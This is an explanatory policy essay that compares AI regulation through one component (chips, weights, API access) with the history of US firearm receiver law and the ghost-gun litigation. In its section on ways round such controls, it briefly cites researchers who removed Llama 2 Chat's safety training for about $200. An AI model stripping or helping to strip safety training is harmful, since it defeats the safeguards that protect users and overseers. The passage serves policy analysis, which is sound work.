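# Controlling AI through a single component: the lesson of firearm receivers

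## What does it mean to control AI through one component?

A regulator may want to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems but have the staff and legal power to monitor only one thing. It could choose the specialised chips that developers need to build such systems, the file that holds a finished system, or the online service through which customers use the system. Each choice puts the duties on different companies and leaves something unmonitored.

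A single-component control is a law whose rules (a licence, a record, a check on the buyer, a ban) apply because of one part, input or access point of a larger thing. American gun law, for example, treats the frame or receiver, the main structural part of a gun, as a firearm by itself. The serial number and background check therefore apply to that part, and buyers can order most other parts like ordinary hardware.

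A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that few suppliers control and most users cannot avoid. Arguments about AI often confuse chokepoints with regulated parts. Lawmakers can impose duties on any part they like, but doing so does not make it a chokepoint. The firearm receiver is a regulated part but not a chokepoint, since many firms make receivers and a private person can make one too.

People may try to get around such a law through decomposition and reassembly. Decomposition means obtaining or making the parts separately, so that no single step triggers the control. Reassembly means putting those parts together into the working capability. Decomposition only helps people who can reassemble the parts, and how hard that is varies greatly between technologies.

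Governments accept the limits of watching one part because one part is easier to administer. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball draws on an older idea that states simplify what they govern into units they can record, as they once did with standard weights and measures. He thinks policymakers settled on counting computing power because it made AI "administratively legible". Fewer parties also have to agree when only a few control the part. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief that does not state the organisation's official position, so few actors hold the technology for advanced computing that an international verification system would need the consent of only a small number.

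### How developers make an AI system, and where a control could sit

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms (the instructions for learning from the data) and computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic.

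The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A cheaper second stage, post-training, refines the model for its intended uses, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download these open-weight models, alter them and run them on their own machines. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

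Lawyers have divided this process in several ways. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in a law review article on open AI models, separate compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model). Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list seven kinds of actor that a law could regulate, from chip makers to end users. The proposals that rely mainly on controlling one component concentrate on a few points in the process.

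| Point in the process | What happens there | Control that would sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sale | A few firms design, make and sell AI chips | Export licences, a register of chips |
| Cloud rental | Developers rent chips by the hour | Know-your-customer checks, which oblige the seller to establish who is buying and for whom |
| Training | Compute and data become weights | Duties above a set number of FLOP |
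| Weights | Developers store the file or publish it | Security rules, export controls, limits on release |
| API access | Customers send requests to a model they do not hold | Checks on who asks, for what and how much |

The United States has tried every option in this table since 2022. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and told the Commerce Department to draw up customer checks for cloud companies. President Trump repealed it in January 2025. That same month, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that extended export controls to the weights of certain closed models. The rule exempted published weights, as the LessWrong essay *The open-weight paradox* points out, and the Trump administration scrapped it too. In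 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in a Lawfare essay that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everybody.

### The case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for intervening in AI through compute. It argues that compute is important because the amount behind notable models had doubled roughly every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. It also argues that four properties of compute make intervention feasible.

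Compute is detectable because a supercomputer that trains a leading model contains tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others. Data and algorithms lack this quality because anyone can copy them for almost nothing once they are published. Sastry and colleagues recall the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

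The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein, restating the case in March 2026, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80–95% and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading factories use to print the finest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

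| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. The paper also explains why regulators should not just wait and police harmful uses. A single copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware, so nobody could expect to find every copy, and a criminal group or hostile state that had stolen the weights would have little to fear from legal penalties. Training is much harder to hide. The burden of regulation can also be narrow, because these data-centre chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, by the same group's estimate.

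Most of the objections appear in the paper too. A satellite picture can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Some specialised models need little compute. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Algorithms also improve, so reaching any given ability takes less compute every year. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier moves as well, and that each year's most capable models will still come from the few actors who can afford the largest training runs. That answer works if the danger comes from having the most capable models. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm, the compute needed to reach it will eventually fall within the capacity of hardware that no regulator monitors.

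Later proposals rely heavily on this argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, and would make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, based on rules about who may produce, sell or use advanced compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the policy instruments and accepts the case for governing AI through compute, but criticizes the instruments for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. Circumstances have also changed since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation and training spread over several sites have already reduced many projects' dependence on large central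 computing facilities. Even a chokepoint that works may leave the state dependent on whoever operates it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which deals with military AI, gives the example of a provider that can deny a disputed command.

Some people would rather guard a model's weights, because anyone who has them has the finished capability and can use it without a training run or the developer's permission. Others prefer to control access because it is more precise. A provider can refuse one request or cut off one customer, while a limit on chips affects medical research and weapons work alike.

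### Three ways round

People can defeat a component control by violating it through smuggling, theft or fraud. They can also get around it without triggering it, and three methods of doing so recur across very different technologies.

People can avoid a rule by staying just outside its legal definition, and the boundary is especially precise when it is a number. A split receiver divides the functions that the old legal definition gave to one part among two or more, so that no part clearly meets the definition. Similarly, an AI developer can end a training run short of the number of FLOP at which duties begin.

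A person can also get the controlled item unfinished and complete it. The gun trade sold "80% receivers", which did not meet the legal definition until the buyer finished them at home. In AI, a person can download an open-weight model and train it a little further. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200, almost nothing next to the large sum Meta had spent on that training.

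The remaining method is substitution, which means doing without the regulated part. Somebody who prints a gun from a design file never meets a seller who must run a check, and a developer who cannot afford a huge training run can train a model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples of a leading model's output. It adds that distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy. A legislature can redraw a definition to cover a split or unfinished part, but this does much less against substitution because the regulated part is no longer involved.

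Some analysts conclude that controls on a single component will always fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) holds that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of control instead. Its evidence is mostly about chips. It cites reports of widespread smuggling and the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite American restrictions. But it also acknowledges that the restrictions limit Chinese firms' computing resources. A control can be partly circumvented and still have an effect, and the size of that effect is an empirical question whose answer differs by component.

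### What the comparison with guns is for

Some arguments about AI policy already refer to guns. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* likens the claim that a ban on open weights would bind only the law-abiding to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Such comparisons can mislead, but they can also be useful where the two things differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that much of their value did not depend on the two fields being alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI.

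The history of the receiver can be tested against each AI component in turn, and the comparison may fail. Chips are a poor match. A hobbyist can finish a receiver in a garage but cannot make an advanced AI chip, so controls on chips have an advantage that gun law never had. Model weights are harder to control than receivers, because anyone who has a published file can copy it without limit. The closest equivalent among guns is the design file for a printed gun. In a U.S. federal appeals case over the distribution of such files, Lawfare recounts, a dissenting judge compared them to software by citing an earlier ruling about computer code for unlocking DVDs.

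## Why did American gun law settle on one part, and how did the part stop matching the gun?

Before American gun law settled on one part, the Federal Firearms Act of 1938 defined a firearm as any weapon designed to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, and included "any part or parts of such weapon". Read literally, the Act covered a trigger spring in the same way as a rifle.

Officials found this unworkable. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (2024), the gun industry's trade association, traces the history in a brief to the Supreme Court. By 1948 the Treasury, which then enforced gun law, required licensed businesses to record disassembled guns but not loose parts. But the statute remained as broad as before, and in 1966 a federal appeals court held that it covered magazines for the Browning automatic rifle because the rifle could not fire automatically without them. Federal regulations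 did not require serial numbers on new guns until 1958, and even then exempted shotguns and .22 calibre rifles.

In 1963 the Treasury told a Senate subcommittee that it was "impracticable, if not impossible" to treat every part as a working weapon. It objected mainly to the record-keeping, because small parts are hard to identify by serial number, and it had no objection to narrowing the definition to frames and receivers. Senator Dodd gave the same reason in 1965, and the House and Senate repeated it in their 1968 reports. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the gun laws today, collected these statements in its proposed rule *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2021). Congress chose the receiver because officials could keep count of it, which is much the same reason AI policymakers are drawn to chips.

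### What the 1968 Act attached to the receiver

Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968 shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Senator Robert Kennedy. It had found that criminals could too easily get guns that the police could not trace, often by mail order. The Act's definition of a firearm begins with (A) any weapon that will fire a projectile, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It continues with (B) the frame or receiver of any such weapon. A bare receiver is therefore a firearm in law even when a shop sells it alone, and four duties come with it:

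- Anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms needs a federal licence.
- Makers and importers must engrave or cast a serial number on the frame or receiver.
- Licensed businesses must keep records of what they make, acquire and sell.
- Licensed sellers must run a background check before they hand a firearm to a private buyer. Congress added this duty later, through the Brady Act of 1993.

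The duties have two purposes, as the Supreme Court explained in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The background check is meant to keep guns from criminals. The licence, serial number and records let the police trace a gun from a crime scene to the maker, then to the dealer and the buyer. Both purposes depend on the receiver. If a buyer can get a receiver without a check, no later step in buying an ordinary gun will require one.

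Congress did not define "frame or receiver". The Treasury defined it in a December 1968 regulation as the part "which provides housing for the hammer, bolt or breechblock, and firing mechanism", and added that this part is usually threaded at the front to take the barrel. The hammer swings to strike the firing pin. The bolt or breechblock closes the rear of the barrel when the gun fires, and the firing mechanism is the group of parts that sets off the cartridge.

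Nobody objected to this wording at the Treasury's public hearing, according to the National Shooting Sports Foundation, and one industry witness praised its clarity. The complaints were that many frames were too small to carry all the markings the Treasury wanted. The Treasury therefore allowed makers to put everything except the serial number on the barrel.

### Where the definition fits and where it does not

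A revolver is easy to classify because its single frame holds the hammer and firing mechanism, closes off the rear of the cartridge and attaches to the barrel at the front. An AR-15 rifle comes apart into two halves, the upper and lower receivers, which divide the functions in the definition between them.

| Function in the 1968 definition | Revolver | AR-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses the hammer | Frame | Lower receiver |
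| Houses the bolt or breechblock | Frame | Upper receiver |
| Houses the firing mechanism | Frame | Lower receiver |
| Takes the barrel | Frame | Upper receiver |

Neither half of the AR-15 does everything on the list. Glock pistols, which became popular in the 1980s, also have two main pieces, and they fire with a spring-driven striker, so they have no hammer to house.

Some guns already failed the test when the Treasury wrote it. ATF names the Colt 1911 pistol, the Belgian FN FAL rifle and the AR-15 with its military version, the M-16, but adds that they were made almost entirely for armies. According to an internal memorandum from February 1973, Colt had made 2,752,812 AR-15 and M-16 rifles for the military and 25,774 for civilians, who thus received less than 1 percent. The civilian market changed after Colt's patent expired in 1977 and dozens of other companies began to make their own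 versions. By January 2020, AP reported, the industry estimated that more than 17 million AR-15-style rifles were in circulation. The appeals court that later heard the challenge to ATF's new rule agreed, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that the old definition had covered most guns of its era.

ATF and its predecessors dealt with the mismatch case by case. An internal Treasury memorandum of March 1971 treated the lower half of the M-16 as the receiver because it came closest to the definition. Its author called this "the only practical solution" for licensing and serial numbers but foresaw "some difficulty" in prosecuting people who had only the lower part, according to the firearms lawyer Johanna Reeves in Small Arms Review in 2020. In 1972 ATF gave the same answer about the AR-15 in a private letter to a California gun seller. In 1977 its lawyers decided that the upper half of the FN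 FAL was the receiver, since that half accepted the parts for automatic fire. They noted that a man had already pleaded guilty to possessing a machine gun on the basis of the lower half.

ATF came to weigh seven factors when it classified a gun, including the maker's intention, the custom of the trade, and whether a part could carry a serial number that was hard to remove. The results were workable. Makers stamped the number on the AR-15's lower receiver, dealers ran checks on it, and the trade came to regard that part as the gun. But ATF never wrote any of this into the regulation.

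### The court cases

The problem predicted in the 1971 memorandum reached court 45 years later. In July 2015 Alejandro Jimenez, a convicted felon barred from buying guns, met an undercover ATF agent in Concord, California, and paid for an AR-15 lower receiver. It had been milled to accept a part for automatic fire, but that part was missing. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a machine gun because the law treats a machine gun's receiver as a machine gun. Jimenez argued that his purchase did not meet the published definition of a receiver.

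The government conceded that the part "does not perfectly fit" the definition but argued that Jimenez should have known ATF's view anyway. Judge James Donato asked how he could have known it. The 1971 memorandum and the 1972 letter had apparently never reached the public, and the 1977 advice on the FN FAL showed that ATF's own staff had disagreed about split receivers. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, so in June 2016 Donato dismissed the charges to the extent that they depended on the part being a receiver. He left prosecutors free to argue that it was a part made solely for converting a weapon into a machine gun, which the law bans separately, but they did not. They abandoned the case in July, according to a CNN report quoted in *The ATF's Definition of an AR-15 Lower as a Firearm*, an article on the website The Truth About Guns.

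Attorney General Loretta Lynch sent the ruling to the Speaker of the House that September. In her Justice Department letter (2016), she explained that the government would not appeal, and that ATF should change the regulation if it wanted the definition to cover the lower receiver. More than three years later, AP found no public record that ATF had done so.

Joseph Roh ran a machine shop in Fullerton, California, and had no licence to make guns. According to Reeves, he held "build parties" where customers brought partly machined blanks. Each customer pressed a button to start the milling machine, and Roh's shop did the rest. ATF told him in December 2013 to stop, and in 2014 prosecutors charged him with unlicensed manufacture. After a trial without a jury, the judge circulated a tentative order in 2019 acquitting him on the receivers, because a finished AR-15 lower has no bolt or breechblock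 and the barrel does not attach to it. The judge also objected to how ATF classified guns, since staff answered individual inquiries, usually without consulting a lawyer, and the public could not look up the answers. The judge held that ATF's opinion was not law, even though Roh knew it very well.

The tentative order in *United States v. Roh* was only a partial win for Roh, because it also found enough evidence to convict him of making and selling complete guns, which about a quarter of his customers had received. Before the order became final, Roh pleaded guilty in a deal in which prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution for a year. They had warned in 2018 that a ruling against them would seriously weaken ATF's power to trace and regulate guns across the country, so they had a strong reason to avoid one. The tentative order was not binding, but ATF later listed the decision, which it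 dated 27 July 2020, among those that had gone against it.

The third defendant, Richard Rowold, also had felony convictions. Prosecutors in Ohio alleged that he had used another man, Steven Robison, to buy fifty lower receivers for him. They charged both men with making a false statement to acquire firearms, and Rowold with possessing fifteen of the receivers. Experts for both sides agreed that the receivers were empty housings that, in a complete rifle, would hold the hammer and the firing mechanism but not the bolt. Judge James Carr dismissed the whole indictment on 18 December 2019. In *United States v. Rowold* (2019), he read the regulation as a plain list of three things that one part must hold, and the lower receiver held only two.

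Individual trial judges made these rulings, and other courts did not have to follow them. AP counted at least five defendants who had benefited since 2016, a period with thousands of federal gun cases a year. Most defendants never raised the point. In November 2019 a court sentenced Jason Scott Pedro of Oklahoma to seven years in prison after police found loaded magazines and a lower receiver in his truck. Court records contain no sign that his lawyer questioned whether the receiver was a gun.

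### How many guns had no receiver?

ATF responded by rewriting the definition in a 2022 final rule of the same name, parts of which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. In the rule, ATF warned that if courts generally followed these judges, "as many as 90 percent of all firearms" in the United States might have no regulated part. Companies could then make and sell both halves of a rifle without a licence, a serial number or a record. People barred from owning guns could buy the halves without a background check and quickly assemble them.

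At the Rowold hearing, Daniel Hoffman of ATF estimated that about 10 percent of guns now in production have a part that meets the legal definition of a receiver. Daniel O'Kelly, the defence expert and a former ATF agent, thought that about 90 percent of semiautomatic pistols have no part with more than one of the features the definition lists. Both were talking about kinds of gun, and neither had counted the guns Americans already own. Revolvers and other single-frame designs were more common in the past, so the share of all guns with no qualifying part is probably lower than 90 percent. ATF was also arguing for a new rule at the time and had reason to prefer a high estimate of that share. But the experts for both sides agreed on the main point, and ATF's more modest statement that split designs make up the majority of American guns is hard to dispute.

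### Unfinished receivers and kits

The other gap in the law concerned guns whose receiver everyone could identify. A block of metal or plastic becomes a receiver at some stage of manufacture, and the 1968 definition did not say which. ATF answered this question too by examining samples and writing letters. It told Roh, for example, that some machined AR-15 parts he had submitted were not firearms. Under a 2015 ATF ruling, a block for an AR-type rifle becomes a receiver when someone begins to form the cavity for the trigger parts. Under the same ruling, a business could not avoid the licence requirement by holding build parties, where customers worked its machines themselves.

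This left room for the "80% receiver", an unfinished part that ATF did not yet classify as a receiver. The percentage had no legal meaning. The part needed no serial number, and its seller needed no licence and ran no background check. Some companies sold it in a kit with the rest of the gun's parts.

In 1968, milling equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns reliably, the Supreme Court noted, citing ATF. Cheaper tools, reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that. Gary Restaino, then ATF's acting director, wrote in a report foreword quoted by UPI (2022) that home gunmaking had become easier since the early 2000s because of better designs and the sale of parts and information online. Some kits still lacked essential parts and required special skill and equipment, while others contained everything for a pistol and took perhaps half an hour to complete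 with common tools.

The companies had a consistent legal position. When the kit seller JSD (2024) was sued over a pistol that a customer had allegedly assembled from its kit, it replied that it had sold inoperable parts and an unfinished frame, which nobody could assemble into a gun in that condition. By this reasoning, it had not sold a firearm, so the duties of a firearm seller did not apply. The buyer did not have those duties either, because a person who makes a gun for personal use is not in the business of making guns, and federal law does not require a serial number on the gun. It was still a crime for a felon to have the finished gun, but no seller had to find out whether the buyer was a felon.

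Police began to find more of these weapons, which became known as ghost guns. The Supreme Court gives the numbers that law enforcement agencies submitted to ATF for tracing as about 1,600 in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF published a yearly series in its 2022 rule:

| Year | Suspected ghost guns that police recovered and reported to ATF | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,758 | – |
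| 2017 | 2,552 | 45% |
| 2018 | 3,960 | 55% |
| 2019 | 7,517 | 90% |
| 2020 | 10,109 | 34% |
| 2021 | 19,344 | 91% |

The two sources differ for 2017. A later Justice Department announcement gives 1,629, in line with the Supreme Court's figure, and ATF explains that it revises its counts as police add detail to old traces. From 2017 to 2021, the count rose nearly twelvefold according to one source and between seven- and eightfold according to the other.

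Neither series measures how many ghost guns exist or how many crimes people commit with them. ATF thinks its totals are far too low, because some police forces mistake home-made guns for factory ones and others do not trace guns without a serial number. Some of the growth may also reflect officers learning to recognise and report ghost guns. However, trace requests for all guns rose by only 52 percent between 2017 and 2023, so a general increase in tracing cannot explain the trend. Police made nearly 1.3 million trace requests in 2022 and 2023 together, which suggests that even in 2021 ghost guns made up only a few percent of a year's total. ATF linked 692 homicides or attempted homicides to the ghost guns reported from 2016 to 2021.

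### Drift and design to the line

The split receiver and the unfinished receiver were both gaps in the same definition, but they came about differently. Nobody designed the AR-15 to escape the Gun Control Act. Armies were using it before the Act existed, and when it reached the civilian market, its makers put serial numbers on the lower receiver as ATF asked. But the definition no longer described most guns. For decades this did little practical harm, because the industry followed ATF's letters rather than the regulation. That changed when the government tried to imprison people under a regulation that did not cover what they had done.

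The opposite happened with unfinished receivers. ATF's line was reasonably clear to sellers, and they complied with it while supplying nearly everything that the Act had meant to control. They did not need to win a court case, because ATF itself had classed the products as something other than firearms. A regulator can repair design drift by updating the text to match what the industry already does, as ATF did for existing split designs. But when a product was designed around the legal line, a new line may lead to a new product. Rules for AI could face both problems. A rule that describes a powerful model by how developers trained such models in one year can go out of date without anyone trying to evade it.

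Makers and hobbyists deny that they were evading anything. In their *Brief of Respondents* (2024), the gun-rights group Second Amendment Foundation and its co-respondents, who include the company Defense Distributed, point out that Congress stated in the 1968 Act that it did not intend to discourage private gun ownership for lawful purposes. They argue that Congress covered commercial guns and their actual receivers without making private gunmaking a crime. The National Shooting Sports Foundation adds that Congress once regulated "any part or parts" and deliberately stopped doing so. Its lawyers write that if a statute defined a car to include its chassis, nobody would call a partial chassis a car. They also note that in 1968 senators removed a provision that would have made it a crime to break the agency's regulations, because they wanted only Congress to define crimes.

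They are right about private gunmaking, and ATF agrees: even its 2022 rule lets people make unmarked guns for their own use. Their case is weaker for the companies. The Act's duties apply to people in the gun business, and a firm that mails all the parts of a pistol to a stranger closely resembles the mail-order trade that Congress wanted to stop. The sellers could answer that ATF had approved their products, and that the government cannot punish people under a definition that does not cover what they did, as Jimenez's case had shown. The dispute was therefore about commercial sale, and about how little work a seller could leave to the buyer before the product counted as a gun.

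## What happened when the law was extended to unfinished parts?

ATF published the new definition on 26 April 2022. It gave split guns a receiver that a court could recognise and extended the Act to the unfinished parts and kits that companies had been selling without checks. The change for split guns has caused little trouble. A legal challenge to the change for unfinished parts reached the Supreme Court and returned to the lower courts, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that change unconstitutional.

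### One component instead of three

The 1968 regulation described a part that housed the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism. Under ATF's *Definition of Frame or Receiver*, which replaced it, the part needs to house only one component. In a handgun, the frame is the part that holds the sear, a catch that keeps the hammer or striker back until the gun fires. In a rifle or shotgun, the receiver is the part that holds the bolt or whatever else seals the breech. ATF also gave examples. The frame of a Glock pistol is its lower portion, and the receiver of an FN FAL rifle is its upper half.

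The AR-15 does not fit the new test either, because its bolt is in the upper half and its serial number is on the lower. ATF dealt with this by keeping almost every classification of a complete weapon that it had made before the new rule, explicitly including its classification of the AR-15's lower receiver. Covering the country's most popular rifle by an exception is untidy, but a person in Alejandro Jimenez's position can now look up which part is regulated, which Judge Donato had found impossible in 2016. The companies and hobbyists who sued over the 2022 rule did not challenge this part of it in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court left it in place.

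For unfinished parts, ATF borrowed the word "readily" from the Act's clause on weapons. Under the 2022 rule, a "partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional" frame or receiver counts as a frame or receiver if its maker designed it to be completed or if someone could readily complete it. A kit of parts counts as a firearm on much the same test. Anyone in the business of selling either must meet the Act's usual duties. ATF also cancelled every earlier finding that a particular unfinished part was not a receiver, so sellers could no longer rely on the letters containing those findings.

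The law's reach then depends on the word "readily". TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) lists the eight factors ATF weighs: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, the availability of other parts, scope and feasibility. Scope means how much of the item has to change, and feasibility means whether the work would ruin it. ATF set no weight or cut-off for any factor, and it may consider others.

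The rule has an outer limit. Raw material stays outside, and so does a forging, casting or printed body until it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". ATF illustrated where the limit falls:

| Item | Status under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| Unformed block of metal, liquid polymer | Raw material, not a receiver |
| AR-15 blank whose critical interior areas nobody has begun to form, without tools or instructions | Not a receiver |
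| Blank with a compatible jig, a guide that shows where to cut | Receiver |
| Blank with guide holes already in the right place | Receiver |
| Finished receiver that someone has cut into pieces but not destroyed | Receiver |

The same piece of metal can appear in the second or third row, depending on what comes with it, so an inspector can no longer classify a part by examining it alone. ATF reasons that a seller who supplies the guide has removed most of the difficulty, so it looks at the whole package, including tools, instructions and even marketing material. This is an aggregation rule, which considers separate items together when deciding whether they cross the legal line. It responds to sellers who shipped a nearly finished receiver in the same box as what was needed to finish it.

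### Is a kit a weapon?

Gun makers and home gunsmiths sued before ATF could enforce the rule. In 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court in Fort Worth, Texas, struck it down. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, largely agreed. It held that the Act covers neither kits, however complete, nor unfinished receivers.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, started from Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. ATF had given the kit to someone who had never seen one, and that person made a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools and public YouTube videos.

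Gorsuch had to show that the kit was already a "weapon" before the 21 minutes of assembly began. He relied partly on ordinary speech, in which people name objects by their intended purpose. An author may ask a friend to read her novel when it is still a manuscript, and a shopper may speak of the table he just bought at IKEA when it is still in a box. Gorsuch also relied on the statute, which expressly includes starter guns. These fire blanks at sporting events, and a person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. He reasoned that if a starter gun is a weapon that someone can readily convert, a kit that takes no more time or skill must be one too.

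The receiver was the harder half of the case, because Congress included the phrase "readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames and receivers. Gorsuch answered that "frame" and "receiver" can also describe unfinished things in ordinary speech, and that the Act requires a serial number on the "receiver or frame" of some weapons that do not yet have a finished one. ATF had also treated some unfinished receivers as receivers for decades, and the plaintiffs told the Court that they did not object to that practice. That left them disputing only how far ATF's authority extended, although their lawsuit claimed that ATF could not regulate unfinished receivers at all.

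That mismatch limited what the ruling settled. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. The Court accepted, for this case, that such a challenge fails if the rule is consistent with the Act in at least some applications, so it was enough for Gorsuch to find one kit and one nearly finished frame that the Act covered. He compared the problem of drawing a line between covered and uncovered products to a heap of sand. If you remove the grains one at a time, at some point there is no heap, but nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Some kits may be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count as weapons, and he left those for later cases. He also left open how much weight ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions, which separate the second row of the table above from the third.

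Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about people who try to obey the law. "The line is not entirely clear", he wrote, and the penalties include prison. He took some comfort that, for offences involving licences, records or serial numbers, the government must prove a wilful violation, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The background-check offence has no such requirement, so a seller can commit it by knowing the facts without knowing the law. Kavanaugh expected the government to keep to its statement that it would probably not charge such a person. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry unfounded, because a maker in doubt can send ATF a sample and ask.

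Justice Clarence Thomas's best argument in dissent was that Congress used broadening language for weapons, silencers and destructive devices such as grenades, but not for frames and receivers, so a part that someone still has to convert into a receiver is not one yet. ATF had told a court the same thing in January 2021, in a brief that Thomas quoted at length. He objected just as strongly to classifying a part by its accessories, and reproduced ATF's pictures of two unfinished receivers that differed only in the jig and drill bits beside one of them. He also feared for owners of ordinary AR-15s. The law on machine guns covers machine-gun receivers too, so if a part already is whatever someone can readily turn it into, an AR-15 receiver might count as a machine gun. The majority replied that the machine-gun law was a different statute and that the government had disclaimed any such reading.

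Thomas's reading of the receiver clause follows its words more closely than the majority's. He is less persuasive on complete kits, because the clause on weapons does cover things that cannot yet fire. Justice Samuel Alito also dissented, mainly because he thought the parties had never properly argued about the test for a facial challenge. But he agreed that the rule matched the Act in the extreme cases Gorsuch chose. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that Congress's 1968 law allows ATF to regulate a pistol kit that a novice can finish in 21 minutes.

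### The rule returns to Texas

The Supreme Court had considered only whether the Act allows the rule, not whether the Constitution does. The case went back to Texas, where two of the challengers, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that the rule was unconstitutional. O'Connor ruled for them on two grounds on 17 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

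One ground was vagueness under the Fifth Amendment, whose guarantee of due process includes the fair-notice principle that had helped Jimenez. O'Connor found that a test with eight unweighted factors came down to "guesswork and intuition", as quoted in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, an article by Josh C on the gun-trade site The Firearm Blog. O'Connor made the same complaint about "clearly identifiable". The rule does not fix the point, between a block of metal and a finished gun, at which the object becomes a firearm.

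This is the same problem as Gorsuch's heap of sand. Gorsuch thought a blurred edge was no reason to throw out the clear cases, but O'Connor held that it made the provisions void. On O'Connor's reasoning, the Act's own clause on weapons is also open to attack, because Congress used the word "readily" there just as ATF did in its rule on kits. A defender of O'Connor could say that ATF made the problem worse by listing factors without saying how to weigh them, whereas the Act at least gives courts the starter gun as a comparison.

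The other ground was the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. When a law burdens conduct that the amendment covers, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The government cited colonial laws that required safety tests of gun barrels and regulated the storage of gunpowder. O'Connor rejected both because they guarded against accidents, whereas ATF wanted to trace guns and keep them from prohibited buyers. He added that the rule "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing".

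O'Connor's reasoning is weak where it treats a limit on the supply of components as a limit on making guns. The 2022 rule lets people make guns for themselves, and its duties fall on businesses. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, calls the decision "egregiously wrong" and says nobody has a constitutional right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. Everytown is a campaigner, as is the Second Amendment Foundation on the other side, but an appeal would probably depend on the question Everytown raises.

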